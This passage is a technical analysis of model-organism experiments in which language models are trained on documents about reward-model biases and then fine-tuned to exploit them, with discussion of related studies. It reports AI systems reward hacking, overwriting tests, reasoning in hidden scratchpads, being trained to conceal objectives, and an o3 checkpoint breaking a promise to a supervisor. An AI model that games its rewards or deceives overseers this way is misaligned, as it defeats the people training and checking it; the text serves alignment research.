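Document training followed directly by RL also raised exploitation of the held-out biases, so the model doesn't need SFT to extend what it has read to biases that earn no reward. This run is the hardest of the three ablations to compare with the full pipeline, because the researchers also left out the document tag, the disclosure penalty and the adversarial prompts, and stopped after 75 steps instead of 100.

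The shorter run may matter least. A quarter of the prompts in the full RL stage were adversarial, so if the batches were the same size, 100 steps of that stage contained about as many ordinary prompts as 75 steps without adversarial ones. Removing the penalty could have made the biases easier to learn, because the model then had only one thing to learn. Leaving out the tag probably helped most, because it made the facts easier to recall in conversation and so made the model more likely to try a bias. With the tag in place, RL from the same starting point might have achieved much less. For these reasons, the difference between 45% and this result doesn't measure the contribution of SFT.

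When the researchers skipped both documents and SFT, RL taught the model little, because the original Haiku rarely produced anything to reward. A widely used RL method, GRPO, makes the reason easy to see. It compares the scores of several responses to the same prompt, and when all the responses earn the same reward, it has nothing to reinforce. Kim and Choi use groups of eight, a common choice. If a model applies a bias with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of eight responses does so is

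1 − (1 − *p*)⁸.

This comes to 83% at a starting rate of 20%, 8% at 1%, and less than 1% at 0.1%. If a model puts chocolate in an omelette once in a thousand attempts, 100 steps of RL would have almost no examples of that bias to reinforce. Haiku's average starting rate of 23% on trained biases is of little use for estimating the rate of a bias like this, because the average includes biases the model applies by default, such as leaving out the Latin names of plants.

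*RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) reports a similar failure with a different cause. RL could hardly converge without SFT because the starting model followed its task so poorly that nearly all its responses scored very low, and training became unstable. Haiku, by contrast, was already a capable assistant and wrote usable answers, but they lacked the particular oddities that raised the simulated reward.

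Training on documents can give RL occasional successes to reinforce, without any demonstrations. Zhang and colleagues found that RL extended what their small arithmetic models could do when the practice problems were just beyond what pretraining had covered, so that a model failed on most attempts but succeeded on some. Practice on problems the models had already mastered only made their successes more frequent. The researchers recommend choosing problems that a model fails on one attempt but solves within several. Haiku may be in roughly this position after document training, since it has learned about the biases but seldom exhibits them. The comparison is loose because adding chocolate to a recipe takes no skill, but in both cases earlier training determines whether RL has any successes to reinforce.

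This also limits what we can conclude from the run with RL alone. That model hardly learned the trained biases, so it had no habits to generalize from, and we can't infer from its failure on the held-out biases whether RL encourages generalization. The run with SFT and RL is more informative because that model learned some of the trained biases but still did not generalize to the held-out ones.

It is unclear whether SFT does anything for RL beyond supplying samples. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) uses a design that could help to answer this. The researchers fine-tune one copy of a model to produce a target sentence in 20% of its responses and random film dialogue in the other 80%. They fine-tune a second copy in the opposite direction, leave a third alone, and then reward all three for the target. A similar test on Haiku could raise the starting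 rate of the trained biases to 33% by other means, such as short hand-written examples of each, and then apply the same RL. If the held-out biases rose as much as in the full pipeline, the demonstrations would have mattered mainly because they supplied behaviour for RL to reward. If they rose less, the way the model wrote its own demonstrations, while trying to please reward models, would have mattered too.

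### Rewards that reach a held-out bias indirectly

The researchers filtered held-out biases out of the demonstrations but not out of the RL data. RL may therefore have reinforced colour words in Spanish replies that also contained a trained bias.

How strong would this effect have to be? Let *r* be the reward for a reply, and let *H* be 1 if the reply contains the held-out bias and 0 otherwise. Suppose an RL update multiplies the probability of each reply by *e*^(*ηr*), where *η* is a small number that sets the strength of the update, and then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1. The log-odds of the held-out bias change by approximately

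*η* × (average *r* when *H* = 1 − average *r* when *H* = 0).

The colours increase only when replies with them earn more reward on average than replies without them. This increase happens even though nobody rewards the colours directly.

The same formula applies to a trained bias, except that the difference in reward then includes the reward for the bias itself. During Haiku's RL stage, the log-odds rose by 0.46 for held-out biases and by 0.18 for trained ones. For co-occurrence alone to explain this, the difference in reward associated with using a held-out bias would have to be about two and a half times as large as for a trained bias. That seems unlikely, because a held-out bias receives no reward of its own.

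This argument has two weak points. The group averages don't show the individual biases. If many trained biases were already near 0% or 100%, their small rise understates how strong the RL pressure was. The formula also treats every reply separately, but in a real network, raising the probability of one reply also raises the probability of similar ones. This spillover may be how a general inclination grows, so it doesn't count against the researchers' interpretation, but it makes the numbers only a rough guide.

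Kim and Choi provide evidence that rewards can carry very faint associations. In their experiments, a student model wrote lists of invented syllables or numbers, and a judge model with a favourite animal scored them. The student never saw the judge's text and was affected only by its scores, yet its own preference shifted towards the judge's animal. The scores carried the preference because judges tended to favour syllables that shared letters with the animal's name. Kim and Choi established the shift in 17 of 48 combinations of model, judge, list type and animal pair at their stricter threshold. A typical shift was small, changing the relative likelihood of the two animals' names by about 7%, and in four of the successful combinations the student's choice of animal hardly changed. These effects are much smaller than an 11-point rise in visible behaviour.

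Co-occurrence also can't explain the whole rise in the rate on held-out biases, because 17 of the eventual 28 points came by the end of SFT, before any reward. In the run without documents, RL also rewarded the trained biases, but the rate on held-out biases stayed near the baseline. This rules out a reward that favours colour words whatever the model has read, but not co-occurrence in the full pipeline, where the documents give the model a reason to use trained and held-out biases in the same reply.

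Removing the Spanish prompts from RL, and the equivalent prompts for the other four held-out biases, would close this route. Another option would be to adapt Kim and Choi's control. They removed only the part of the reward that differed between judges with different favourite animals, and the shift disappeared. For Haiku, researchers could adjust the reward so that Spanish replies with and without colour words scored the same on average, then check whether the held-out rate still rose.

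### The list of biases and their link to reward models

The documents given to Haiku listed 52 behaviours, such as colour words in Spanish, and connected each one to reward models. Skipping the documents removes both the list and the connection, so the ablation cannot show whether Haiku needed to learn that reward models favour these behaviours or only that the behaviours belong together.

Anthropic argues that only the model's knowledge that the 52 behaviours score highly links them. But Hahm and colleagues show with their characters that behaviours can be linked by much less than a shared payoff. Ducky gains nothing by discouraging friendships, and no reward connects that habit to its way of explaining science. The documents only describe both as traits of one character, but reinforcing one still brings out the other. Haiku's biases also have a common subject, since the documents present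 them all as findings of one Oxford study about how AI assistants behave.

A model can link behaviours that never appear in the same document. Hahm and colleagues added documents about a second character that discourages friendships and recommends whisky. None of the documents mentioned both whisky and the rubber-duck style. After fine-tuning on that style alone, the model recommended whisky in 64% of its responses. The equivalent rates for the other two characters were 71% and 100%. In the same way, a model could link a document about camelCase to one about Spanish colour words through anything they have in common, such as reward models, the Oxford study or AI assistants in general.

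In another test, which has no counterpart among the Haiku ablations, they fine-tuned the document-trained Qwen model on a behaviour similar to the character's own but absent from the documents, such as a love of eagles instead of owls. The character's other behaviour then appeared in at most 10% of responses, compared with 49% to 93% after fine-tuning on the character's own behaviour. This makes it unlikely that just any further fine-tuning would have brought the other behaviour out. However, the instructions for writing some of the documents partly built in this selectivity. They required the documents about the owl-loving character to state that anyone who prefers a different animal also prefers a different tree.

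A similar test for Haiku would train the document-trained model on 47 quirks that the documents never mention. If its use of colour words still increased, further training of any kind might be enough to make the model act on what it had read, and its knowledge of reward models would matter little.

Testing whether the list of 52 behaviours is enough, or whether their link to reward models matters, would require new documents. One set could describe the same behaviours as habits of AI assistants, without mentioning reward models or scores. If the held-out biases rose just as much with this set, the list would be enough. Another set could attribute the 47 trained biases to reward models and the other five to a different source, such as the tastes of literary critics. If those five failed to rise, although the model had read about all 52 behaviours, the link would matter.

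*Taken out of context* removes a narrower part of the training data, an approach that would also suit this question. It trained models on descriptions of ten invented chatbots, with demonstrations for two of them, and made a second version without the descriptions of one chatbot, Pangolin. It then applied RL to both versions. The equivalent for Haiku would be to delete only the documents about Spanish colour words. The model would still learn that reward models have exploitable errors and would still have the other 51 biases to learn from, so any difference in its Spanish would come from that one missing fact. Repeating this for each of the five held-out biases would also show whether all of them contribute to the 25-point difference between the runs with and without documents, or only one or two.

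## The Llama replication, where imitation and preference training differed

The Haiku runs don't show whether demonstrations do more than supply behaviour for RL to reward. Sheshadri and colleagues made a related comparison when they rebuilt the model organism on Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, Meta's open-weight chat model. Because RL needs complicated software, they replaced both SFT and RL with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of responses to train a model to make the better one more probable relative to the worse one. They also trained a version with SFT on only the better responses. Both versions started from the same document-trained model and learned from the same better responses. DPO increased how often the model exploited the held-out biases, while SFT reduced it.

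### From documents to pairs of responses

The researchers trained Llama on the same synthetic documents as Haiku, but without the tag. They then used it to sample six responses to each of a set of prompts from UltraChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. For four of the six, they told the model to maximize its reward-model score and wrote the opening of its scratchpad, which announced a plan to exploit the biases from the Oxford study. They sampled the other two without the instruction or the opening.

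Each response's reward was the number of relevant biases it applied, as judged by another language model. For example, if a user asked for a Python function that prints facts about Peru, a response with camelCase names, Peru's population in brackets and "31.0 days" for July would score 3, and one without these quirks would score 0. The researchers paired the two highest-scoring responses with the two lowest-scoring ones. Since the model exploited the biases less without the instruction, many pairs must have contained an answer written to please reward models and an ordinary one.

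Of the 52 biases in the documents, the researchers used 46 for training and held out five. The remaining one is apparently the claim that reward models punish any admission of flaws in RLHF, which the researchers used in a later round of concealment training.

They trained Llama with LoRA at every stage. The parameters that LoRA adds to each of the model's weight matrices *W* form a product of two thin matrices, *BA*. At the rank they chose, 256, an adapter for a matrix with 8,192 rows and columns has about 4.2 million adjustable numbers, compared with 67 million in the matrix itself. Each stage froze the adapters from earlier stages and added a new one, so the finished model uses

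*W* + *B*₁*A*₁ + *B*₂*A*₂ + *B*₃*A*₃,

with one product each for the documents, DPO and concealment training. DPO therefore could not overwrite the adapter that the model had acquired from the documents, although a later adapter can cancel the effect of an earlier one.

### Exploitation rates under the two methods

The researchers tested five of the 46 trained biases and all five held-out ones, with 100 requests for each. They instructed Claude to write requests where the bias clearly applied but was clearly out of place. For example, a request for the chocolate bias asks for sushi rice. A request for the camelCase bias asks how to name variables according to Python's official style guide, so a model that applies the bias gives the user the opposite of what they asked for.

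The post shows the rates in charts and describes their direction in its text.

| Training after the documents | Trained biases | Held-out biases |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on high-scoring responses | rose | fell below the level after documents alone |
| DPO on pairs | rose much more than with SFT | rose |

Concealment training then left exploitation at about the level DPO had reached.

Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that DPO is more effective at giving model organisms hidden objectives. The rise on held-out biases shows that contrast between responses can spread a behaviour to other biases from the documents. It is less certain whether Llama acquired an objective, because it did poorly on the in-context test. Llama followed a new preference only slightly more often when the prompt attributed that preference to reward models than to someone else, and the confidence intervals largely overlapped.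 Haiku's score on this test rose by 11 points over training.

Overlapping intervals don't rule out an effect. If a model followed 50% of 500 preferences from reward models and 43% of 500 from other sources, the two 95% intervals would overlap, but the interval for the difference would run from about 1 to 13 percentage points. Still, Llama may use the held-out biases only because it imitates the assistants in the documents, and the in-context result is little evidence against this.

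### What the model learns from a pair

For a prompt *x* with a preferred response *y*⁺ and a rejected response *y*⁻, DPO minimizes

−log σ( *β* [ log( *p*(*y*⁺ | *x*) / *p*₀(*y*⁺ | *x*) ) − log( *p*(*y*⁻ | *x*) / *p*₀(*y*⁻ | *x*) ) ] ).

Here *p* is a response's probability under the model being trained, and *p*₀ is its probability under a frozen copy from before DPO. The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*z*)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the constant *β* controls how strongly the loss keeps the model close to the frozen copy.

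Before the first update, *p* equals *p*₀, both logarithms are zero, and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves that of the rejected one, the loss at *β* = 0.1 falls to about 0.63. It would fall by the same amount if the preferred response's probability stayed the same and the rejected one's fell to a quarter of its starting value. The loss depends only on how much the ratio of the two probabilities changes, whereas the SFT loss depends only on the probability of the example.

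This also helps to explain why DPO did better on the trained biases. SFT pulls the rate of a habit towards its rate in the examples and has no reason to go further. Suppose instead that a habit occurs in a share *a* of the preferred responses and a smaller share *b* of the rejected ones. If we consider this habit alone and let DPO run to its optimum, the odds of the habit (its probability divided by the probability of its absence) become

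(odds before DPO) × [ (*a* / (1 − *a*)) ÷ (*b* / (1 − *b*)) ]^(1/*β*).

Haiku's rates can stand in for Llama's. The document-trained Haiku applied the trained biases 31% of the time with the instruction and 21% without it. Imitating the instructed responses would raise the rate to 31%. If the preferred responses show the biases 31% of the time and the rejected ones 21%, the DPO optimum is about 98% at *β* = 0.1, a common setting. Real training stops far short of this, and the researchers used a learning rate 40 times smaller for DPO than for the documents. But even a short DPO run pushes the model to exaggerate whatever distinguishes preferred from rejected responses.

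DPO has also helped where imitation hurt in a different setting. Slides on the website of the RLHF Book, a textbook on training with human feedback, describe an experiment on a model that scored 76.0% on school mathematics problems. SFT on a weaker model's answers lowered the score to 70.3%, while DPO on pairs that preferred a weak model's answers to an even weaker model's raised it to 81.5%. The model could improve without good examples as long as the preferred answers were better than the rejected ones.

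### A Spanish reply that slips through the filter

The exaggeration explains a larger gain with DPO, but not the fall in held-out exploitation with SFT. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that the fall comes from the filter, which removed training data if one classifier judged that a held-out bias was applicable or a second judged that the response had applied it. If the second classifier is more accurate, the examples the filter misses will mostly be ones where the model could have applied a held-out bias but did not.

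Suppose the colour-word bias is one of the five, and a user asks in Spanish for a short description of Peru. The preferred response gives the country's population in brackets and recommends a film. The rejected one does neither, and there are no colour words in either response. The applicability classifier fails to flag the pair and the other classifier finds no colour words, so the pair stays in the data.

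Let *c* be the probability that the model uses a colour word in its reply to this prompt. For a response *y* without one, the log-probability splits into two parts:

log *p*(*y* | *x*) = log(1 − *c*) + log *p*(*y* | *x*, no colour word).

SFT trains the model to maximize this sum for the preferred response. Lowering *c* increases the sum because it raises log(1 − *c*). If *c* starts at 20%, this term adds 0.22 to the loss, and it reaches zero only when the model never uses colour words here. SFT therefore trains the model to leave the colour word out, just as it trains the model to put the population in.

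DPO applies the same split to both responses. The term log((1 − *c*)/(1 − *c*₀)), where *c*₀ is the frozen copy's value of *c*, is added for the preferred response and subtracted for the rejected one, so it cancels. The terms for the population and the film recommendation remain, so the model learns to add those but learns nothing from this pair about colour words. The researchers add that because rejected responses typically exploit no biases, the model can still learn from the contrast a general rule to exploit whatever biases apply, and this rule can then spread to colour words.

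The second classifier matters a good deal for the SFT run. If 100 Spanish replies escape the applicability check and 30 of them contain a colour word, training on all of them would pull the model towards using colour words in 30% of such replies. If the second classifier removes 27 of those 30, only three of the remaining 73 replies contain a colour word, and SFT pulls the model towards about 4%. The extra check, meant to make the data cleaner, would then cause otherwise harmless leaks to train the model against the held-out bias.

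Sheshadri and colleagues offer this as one possible explanation and report no experiment on it. Leaks are plausible because their applicability prompt tells the classifier to be inclusive, but also to be conservative and ignore borderline opportunities. But Spanish is one of the easiest conditions to recognize, and the prompt lists it as an example. Leaks are more likely for a bias that depends on the topic, since a response may touch on the topic only in passing.

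A leak could also explain the fall without explaining why the good examples did so little to offset it. These examples showed the model exploiting dozens of biases, and similar examples apparently made Haiku more inclined to exploit biases in general. If they had the same effect on Llama, a modest number of leaks would have had to outweigh it.

Forgetting is another possible cause. SFT on tens of thousands of ordinary conversations may weaken what the model learned from the documents, at least for biases that the examples never show. Baines and colleagues saw a similar fall on held-out rules of their invented Python dialect. If the model is forgetting the documents, its rate should return to roughly the original Llama's, whereas if it has learned to omit colour words, the rate could fall below that.

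A direct test would be fairly easy because the materials are public. The auditing-agents account on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, hosts an SFT adapter for Llama 3.3 70B and the SFT and DPO datasets, each with about 63,300 rows. Someone could run a better classifier over the data, count the missed examples for each held-out bias and check whether exploitation fell furthest for the biases with the most missed examples. A stronger test would remove those examples and repeat the SFT run. If exploitation of the held-out biases then rose above its level after training on the documents, leakage would have been the main problem.

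The count should include the rejected replies, because leaks could also have produced the rise under DPO. Suppose that colour words appear in 10% of the leaked Spanish replies that were preferred and 2% of those that were rejected. This difference is plausible because more of the preferred replies come from a model instructed to exploit every bias it knows. If the model used colour words 20% of the time beforehand, SFT would lower that rate towards 10%, while DPO would raise it because colour words are more common in the preferred replies. Held-out exploitation would then fall with SFT and rise with DPO, as the researchers observed, without any generalization from the trained biases.

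Length is a similar but smaller concern. Several biases add something to the answer, so the preferred responses are probably longer, and DPO may exaggerate length too. If each sentence has a 3% chance of mentioning a colour, a ten-sentence reply has a 26% chance of mentioning one and a fifteen-sentence reply has a 37% chance. The grading prompt reduces this problem because it requires a response to apply a bias consistently throughout, though that standard is hard to interpret for a single colour word.

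### Why SFT worked on Haiku

In Haiku, SFT raised exploitation of held-out biases by 14 points, so the direction of the effect differed between the two experiments. The experiments also differ in several other ways.

| | Haiku | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Tag before each document | yes | no |
| Responses used for SFT | those that passed the filter | high-scoring ones that passed the filter |
| What the filter removed | cases where a held-out bias could have applied | cases where it could have applied, or where the response applied it |
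| Test requests | ordinary chat requests | requests that make the bias obvious and inappropriate |
| Held-out biases after SFT | rose by 14 points | fell |

The Llama run with DPO used the same base model, the same kind of adapter and the same untagged documents as the run with SFT, and the model's use of the held-out biases increased. These three factors therefore don't always prevent generalization, though each could still make SFT in particular less effective.

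The choice of base model could well explain the difference. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes experiments with about 750 coding problems and 26 kinds of exploit, such as ways to pass a test without solving the problem. After SFT on some of the exploits, models from OpenAI's open GPT-OSS family also used other exploits more often. Models from the Qwen family did so only when the prompt explicitly asked them to hack. The two families responded differently to the same sort of imitation, and Haiku and Llama might too. The Qwen result also suggests a simple check on Llama: give the SFT version the original instruction to maximize its score. If it then exploited the held-out biases freely, it would still have the knowledge behind the behaviour, and SFT would only have failed to make it act on that knowledge unprompted.

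The effect of using adapters is harder to judge. If Anthropic updated all of Haiku's parameters, SFT could have changed how the model used the facts from the documents, whereas in Llama that change had to come from a new adapter trained on top of a frozen one. But a rank-256 adapter has a lot of capacity, and DPO produced generalization with the same setup.

The missing tag should have helped Llama use what it learned from the documents, but it may also have contributed to the fall. Document training raised Haiku's held-out rate by only 3 points, so forgetting the documents entirely would have lowered that rate only slightly. If untagged documents raised Llama's rate by more, forgetting them could produce a clear drop.

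Selecting responses probably made Llama's examples stronger. Suppose each of the four instructed responses has four opportunities to exploit a trained bias and takes each with a probability of 31%, the rate in Haiku's demonstrations. The two responses that exploit the biases most will then take about 46% of their opportunities on average. Each of Llama's examples would therefore have shown the trained biases more often than Haiku's did, which should have made the habits easier to learn. That makes weak demonstrations a less likely explanation for the failure on held-out biases, unless frequent examples encourage a model to learn each habit separately instead of learning what they have in common.

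The requests used to test Llama made exploiting the biases harder than ordinary requests would. In one example given to Claude, someone who has been vomiting blood for two days asks for home remedies, and exploiting the bias means not telling them to see a doctor. A model might use colour words in a casual Spanish reply but still tell this person to see a doctor. The researchers gave Llama the same kind of requests before and after SFT, so difficulty alone cannot make the rate fall, but it could hide a rise that ordinary requests would have revealed. Testing both versions of Llama on ordinary requests would settle this without any new training.

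The direction of the leaks is the only difference that predicts the sign of both results. Examples that Haiku's filter missed at random would have raised Haiku's rate from 20% towards about 31%, while Llama's additional check would have removed most of the replies with the bias and lowered Llama's rate.

If this explanation is right, a few missed examples can largely determine the held-out rate after SFT, and Haiku's 14-point rise at the same stage might come as much from contamination as from generalization. That doubt would not arise if Llama's rate fell because the base models differ.

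### Contrast without reinforcement

The preferred responses in DPO are themselves demonstrations. The researchers sampled all six responses to each prompt before DPO began, and the model never received a score for anything it wrote during training. DPO is therefore not a substitute for RL here, and the experiment does not show that reinforcement generalizes better than demonstration.

In RL, a model that starts adding colour words in a new kind of context can be rewarded immediately for those responses, even if only for other biases they contain. DPO gives no such feedback, but it can raise the probability of a response that the uninstructed model would almost never write, because the researchers supply that response. The Llama run with documents and DPO therefore does not correspond to the Haiku run with documents and RL, even though both skip the SFT stage.

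Training methods can differ in whether the responses are fixed or newly sampled, and in whether the model only imitates good responses or also learns from bad ones. SFT imitates fixed responses, DPO contrasts fixed good and bad responses, and the RL method GRPO contrasts newly sampled ones. A fourth combination would repeatedly sample responses from the current model and train it to imitate the best. Sheshadri and colleagues compared only SFT and DPO, so their result concerns the effect of also learning from bad responses when the responses are fixed.

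Contrast may still partly explain why Haiku's held-out biases rose during RL. GRPO, like DPO, does not directly reinforce or discourage a colour word that is missing from both high-scoring and low-scoring responses. Running all four combinations on the document-trained Llama, with the same filtered prompts and reward classifier, would show whether contrast is enough or whether fresh sampling has an additional effect.

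### Other open models

There appears to be no other replication of the whole pipeline on an open model, even a small one, where running every combination of stages several times would take little compute. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reused the finished Llama model to study whether it could describe its habits. The evidence that DPO generalizes to held-out biases better than SFT in this setting therefore comes from one training run of each kind and one set of five held-out biases.

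Højmark and colleagues ran the closest related test, on gpt-oss-120b, one of OpenAI's open models. They trained copies of it on documents that made opposite claims about what a grader rewards, and measured how far its behaviour shifted towards the grader's supposed preference. The average shift was 33 percentage points for the ordinary model and 86 for a version that other researchers had already trained to cheat on tests. That version learned to exploit its grader before reading about the grader's preferences, the reverse of the order used for Haiku and Llama. Training a model to exploit its grader can apparently make it act more readily on what it later learns about reward, as well as on what it already knows.

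## Experiments on how far stated facts change behaviour

The Haiku results suggest that documents teach a model what reward models score highly, and that later training makes the model inclined to act on this knowledge. If so, a model that has only read about a behaviour should be able to do it when asked but seldom do it unasked. The same later training should also have different effects on models that have read different documents. Researchers have tested both predictions in other settings, with mixed results.

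The underlying ability is called out-of-context reasoning, which means using facts from training that the prompt doesn't contain. For example, a model asked only for an omelette recipe has to recall from its training that reward models like chocolate. If the prompt also states that fact, the model can work from the prompt instead.

### Chatbots described but never shown

*Taken out of context* fine-tuned GPT-3 on descriptions of seven invented chatbots, such as Pangolin, which answers in German, and Aardvark, which answers with a country's calling code. The training data included no examples of these chatbots' replies. The researchers then named a chatbot in the prompt, asked a question and checked whether the model answered as that chatbot would.

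When the training data repeated a single sentence about each chatbot 300 times, the model's accuracy was at most 6%. An untrained model scored 2%, and the researchers attribute the difference to noise. Replacing the copies with 300 paraphrases, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", raised accuracy to 17%. Adding demonstrations of other described chatbots increased it further, but demonstrations without paraphrases had no effect.

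Those extra demonstrations resemble Haiku's SFT stage, which included examples of some of the described biases, while the rest appeared only in the documents. The extra demonstrations helped only when the model had learned the descriptions in a usable form. Haiku learned from far more varied data.

The prompts told GPT-3 which chatbot to be, so the test measures whether a model can act on what it has read, not whether it is inclined to. The comparable figure for Haiku is the 31% it reached when told to maximize its score. Recalling the facts was again easier than acting on them. Even the smallest models learned to state the descriptions when asked, but they were worse than larger models at acting on them.

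A harder version of the test gave only the name of the chatbot's maker, so the model had to combine one document saying that Latent AI makes Pangolin with another saying that Pangolin speaks German. The best score was 9%. Haiku's task is probably closer to this version, since an ordinary request in Spanish mentions neither reward models nor colours.

### Rewarding something the model had only read about

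The researchers also applied RL to LLaMA-7B after the same kind of training. The prompt, in English, asked for a film review by Pangolin, and the reward was

*R* = *s* + 10*g*,

where *s* runs from 0 to 1 and measures how positive the review is, and *g* is 1 if the review is in German and 0 otherwise. The control model, which had not read about Pangolin, learned to write glowing reviews in English and levelled off at a reward of about 0.95. The model that had read about Pangolin wrote in German 88% of the time after 500 steps and earned 9.16.

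The descriptions said only that Pangolin speaks German and did not mention the reward. That was apparently enough for the model to try German occasionally, and RL reinforced those attempts. The Haiku run without demonstrations may have worked the same way. But the LLaMA researchers rewarded German directly, so speaking German is equivalent to a trained bias, and their experiment had no equivalent of the held-out biases.

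After RL, LLaMA tended to answer in German even when the prompt named a different chatbot, so it was no longer using the descriptions. If RL had had the same effect on Haiku, it would have strengthened rewarded biases such as camelCase and chocolate but not held-out ones such as colour words. Instead, the held-out biases rose by 11 points. The number of rewarded behaviours may explain the difference. LLaMA could earn its reward on every prompt by answering in German, but Haiku was rewarded for 47 behaviours that suited different requests, so it still helped to recall which one applied.

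### Learning which statements to rely on

One possible reason that demonstrating some facts makes a model act on others is that the model learns to treat a certain kind of text as reliable. Krasheninnikov et al. (2023) tested this in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, using Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters. They gave famous people made-up aliases and trained the model on definitions of the aliases, mixed with questions and answers about the people behind them. Each definition began with one of two random strings, one marking definitions that always agreed with the answers and the other marking definitions that never did.

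In a second stage, the model was trained on definitions of new aliases, some marked with the reliable string and some with the other, with no questions or answers. It later answered questions about the new aliases better if their definitions had carried the reliable string. Training loss was practically the same for both kinds of definition, so the difference came from how much the model used them, not from how well it had learned to predict their text.

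The effect was small but held up over 20 training runs. It became noticeable at a billion parameters and grew with model size. One result doesn't fit, and the researchers are unsure why. When asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better on definitions with a string it had never seen before than on those with the reliable string.

*Taken out of context* includes a similar test with 60 invented chatbots and two fictional news outlets that described each chatbot differently. The training data confirmed one outlet's account for 40 of the chatbots. For the other 20, GPT-3 gave the more reliable outlet's account 98% of the time when that outlet had always been right, and 92% of the time when it had been right three quarters of the time. However, the model only had to state what each chatbot does. The researchers' early attempts to make it act on the more reliable source were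 inconclusive.

Haiku may have learned something similar. Its demonstrations agreed with the documents about the trained biases, so SFT could have taught it that the Oxford study's claims about AI assistants are true of its own answers. It would then use colour words in Spanish without aiming for a high score. One difficulty is that Haiku was trained on all the documents before any demonstrations, so SFT would have had to change how it used facts it already had. Neither experiment tested that.

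### Documents about reward hacking

*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, an Anthropic study by Hu, Wright and colleagues, is the closest to Haiku in subject matter. Samuel Marks helped develop its document pipeline. Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way that violates the intent of a request. The researchers wrote one set of documents in which Claude always reward hacks when it gets the chance and another in which it never does. Both sets discuss reward hacking without demonstrating it.

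The researchers trained several pretrained models on one set or the other, then gave them tasks that invite shortcuts, such as writing a persuasive review of a phone. The models could reason in a scratchpad that they were told was hidden from oversight. The table shows results for the largest model in one series (XL) and for a base version of Haiku.

| Measure | Model | Before | After "always" documents | After "never" documents |
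|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | XL | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Reward hacking | Haiku | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Reasoning about reward | XL | 0.5% | 7.3% | 2.2% |
| Reasoning about reward | Haiku | 0.1% | 4.5% | 0.3% |

Documents alone therefore changed behaviour in both directions, though the rates stayed below 10%. However, the "always" documents did not increase reward hacking in the model labelled L, and the researchers don't know why. The "never" documents did not reduce it in the smallest model, which often failed to stay on task. The documents were about Claude, so the models may have been conforming to a description, as Haiku may have done with the held-out biases.

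Later training mostly undid these changes. After RL that rewarded only the format of answers, the "always" version of Haiku still tried to overwrite the tests for its Python code in 0.09% of cases, compared with 0.02% for the model without documents. More realistic post-training brought that rate to or near zero. It also removed the increase in deception, except in one variant where deceptive reasoning rose from 0.1% to 1.5%. Slight increases in reward hacking remained under every scheme, but some may be noise.

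Post-training had the opposite effect on Haiku's sycophancy because it rewarded the biases that the documents described, whereas Hu and colleagues trained their models towards ordinary good conduct. Later training seems to bring out behaviour a model has read about only if it rewards that behaviour.

They also found that fine-tuning on example conversations erased more than RL did. They think this is probably because fine-tuning uses text from elsewhere, while RL uses the model's own responses. If so, it may matter a good deal that the document-trained Haiku wrote its own demonstrations.

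In a further test, the researchers first fine-tuned the models to be helpful, and all of them then rarely reasoned about reward. Next, they applied RL in a simple environment that rewarded both honest solutions and hacks. Reward hacking increased in every model, but those trained on the "always" documents reasoned about reward substantially more often than the others. So an effect of documents can disappear during one stage and return in the next, as it would have to if documents were to explain the delayed gains in Haiku. But the reported difference is in what the models wrote in their scratchpads, and reward hacking rose even without the documents. The researchers describe the whole study as preliminary.

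### Changing what a model believes is rewarded

Højmark and colleagues trained on the documents last, to test how much a finished model's behaviour depends on them. The documents describe only what various authorities prefer, never how AI models behave. The researchers checked this by hand, because a model could imitate any AI behaviour the documents described. Conforming to a description of AI assistants is therefore a much less likely explanation for their model's behaviour than for Haiku's.

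Of the two copies that they train on opposite claims, one reads that the automated grader prefers feature *f*, such as a compact Python construction called a list comprehension, while users prefer the alternative, an explicit loop. The other copy reads the reverse. The measure is

(rate of *f* when the grader prefers it and users don't) − (rate of *f* when users prefer it and the grader doesn't).

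A shorter account of the work, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), adds that documents about comprehensions may simply make comprehensions more salient to a model. Reading about colour words could have had the same effect on Haiku. Comparing two copies that have both read about both features largely removes this effect.

The researchers applied the method to four checkpoints from an RL run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. Over 14 coding tests, the average shift towards the grader's preference grew as RL went on. The shifts between users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law changed comparatively little.

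Another experiment tested honesty by requiring the model to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed for its task. The table shows how often the model then broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Documents: grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Documents: grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% |

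Both checkpoints read the same documents, but the difference between the columns is 16 points for the early checkpoint and 78 for the late one. RL on ordinary tasks apparently made the model more responsive to claims about reward. The late checkpoint already broke its promise at a rate close to 87% before reading the documents, so most of the effect came from those that said the grader rewards honesty.

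The researchers examined other explanations, including that a late checkpoint might simply be better at recalling documents, and found none adequate. Better recall should also have widened the shifts that did not involve the grader. However, all the evidence on o3 comes from one RL run.

These results fit the proposed division of labour between training stages well. Stated facts greatly changed the behaviour of a model prepared by earlier training, even though no demonstrations or rewards followed the documents. The experiments resemble Haiku's training less than their shared subject suggests, because Haiku was trained on documents first and trained to act afterwards.

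The preparation can use SFT instead of RL. To check their method, Højmark and colleagues used SFT to make a version of gpt-oss-120b that pleases graders. They instructed the model to side with the grader, kept the transcripts in which it did, removed the instruction and had the model rewrite its reasoning as though pleasing the grader were its own goal. After the contrasting documents, this version's use of comprehensions shifted by 81 points towards the grader and away from users, compared with 29 points for the original model and 83 for the version that had learned to cheat on tests through RL.

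Imitation changed behaviour about as much as reinforcement did on this test. But the transcripts taught the behaviour much more directly than Haiku's demonstrations, because their reasoning was about whom to please, while Haiku's researchers deleted every scratchpad. A version trained to please users was less successful and still sided slightly with the grader against users on three of four tests, perhaps because the original model already leaned that way.

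### The same demonstrations after different documents

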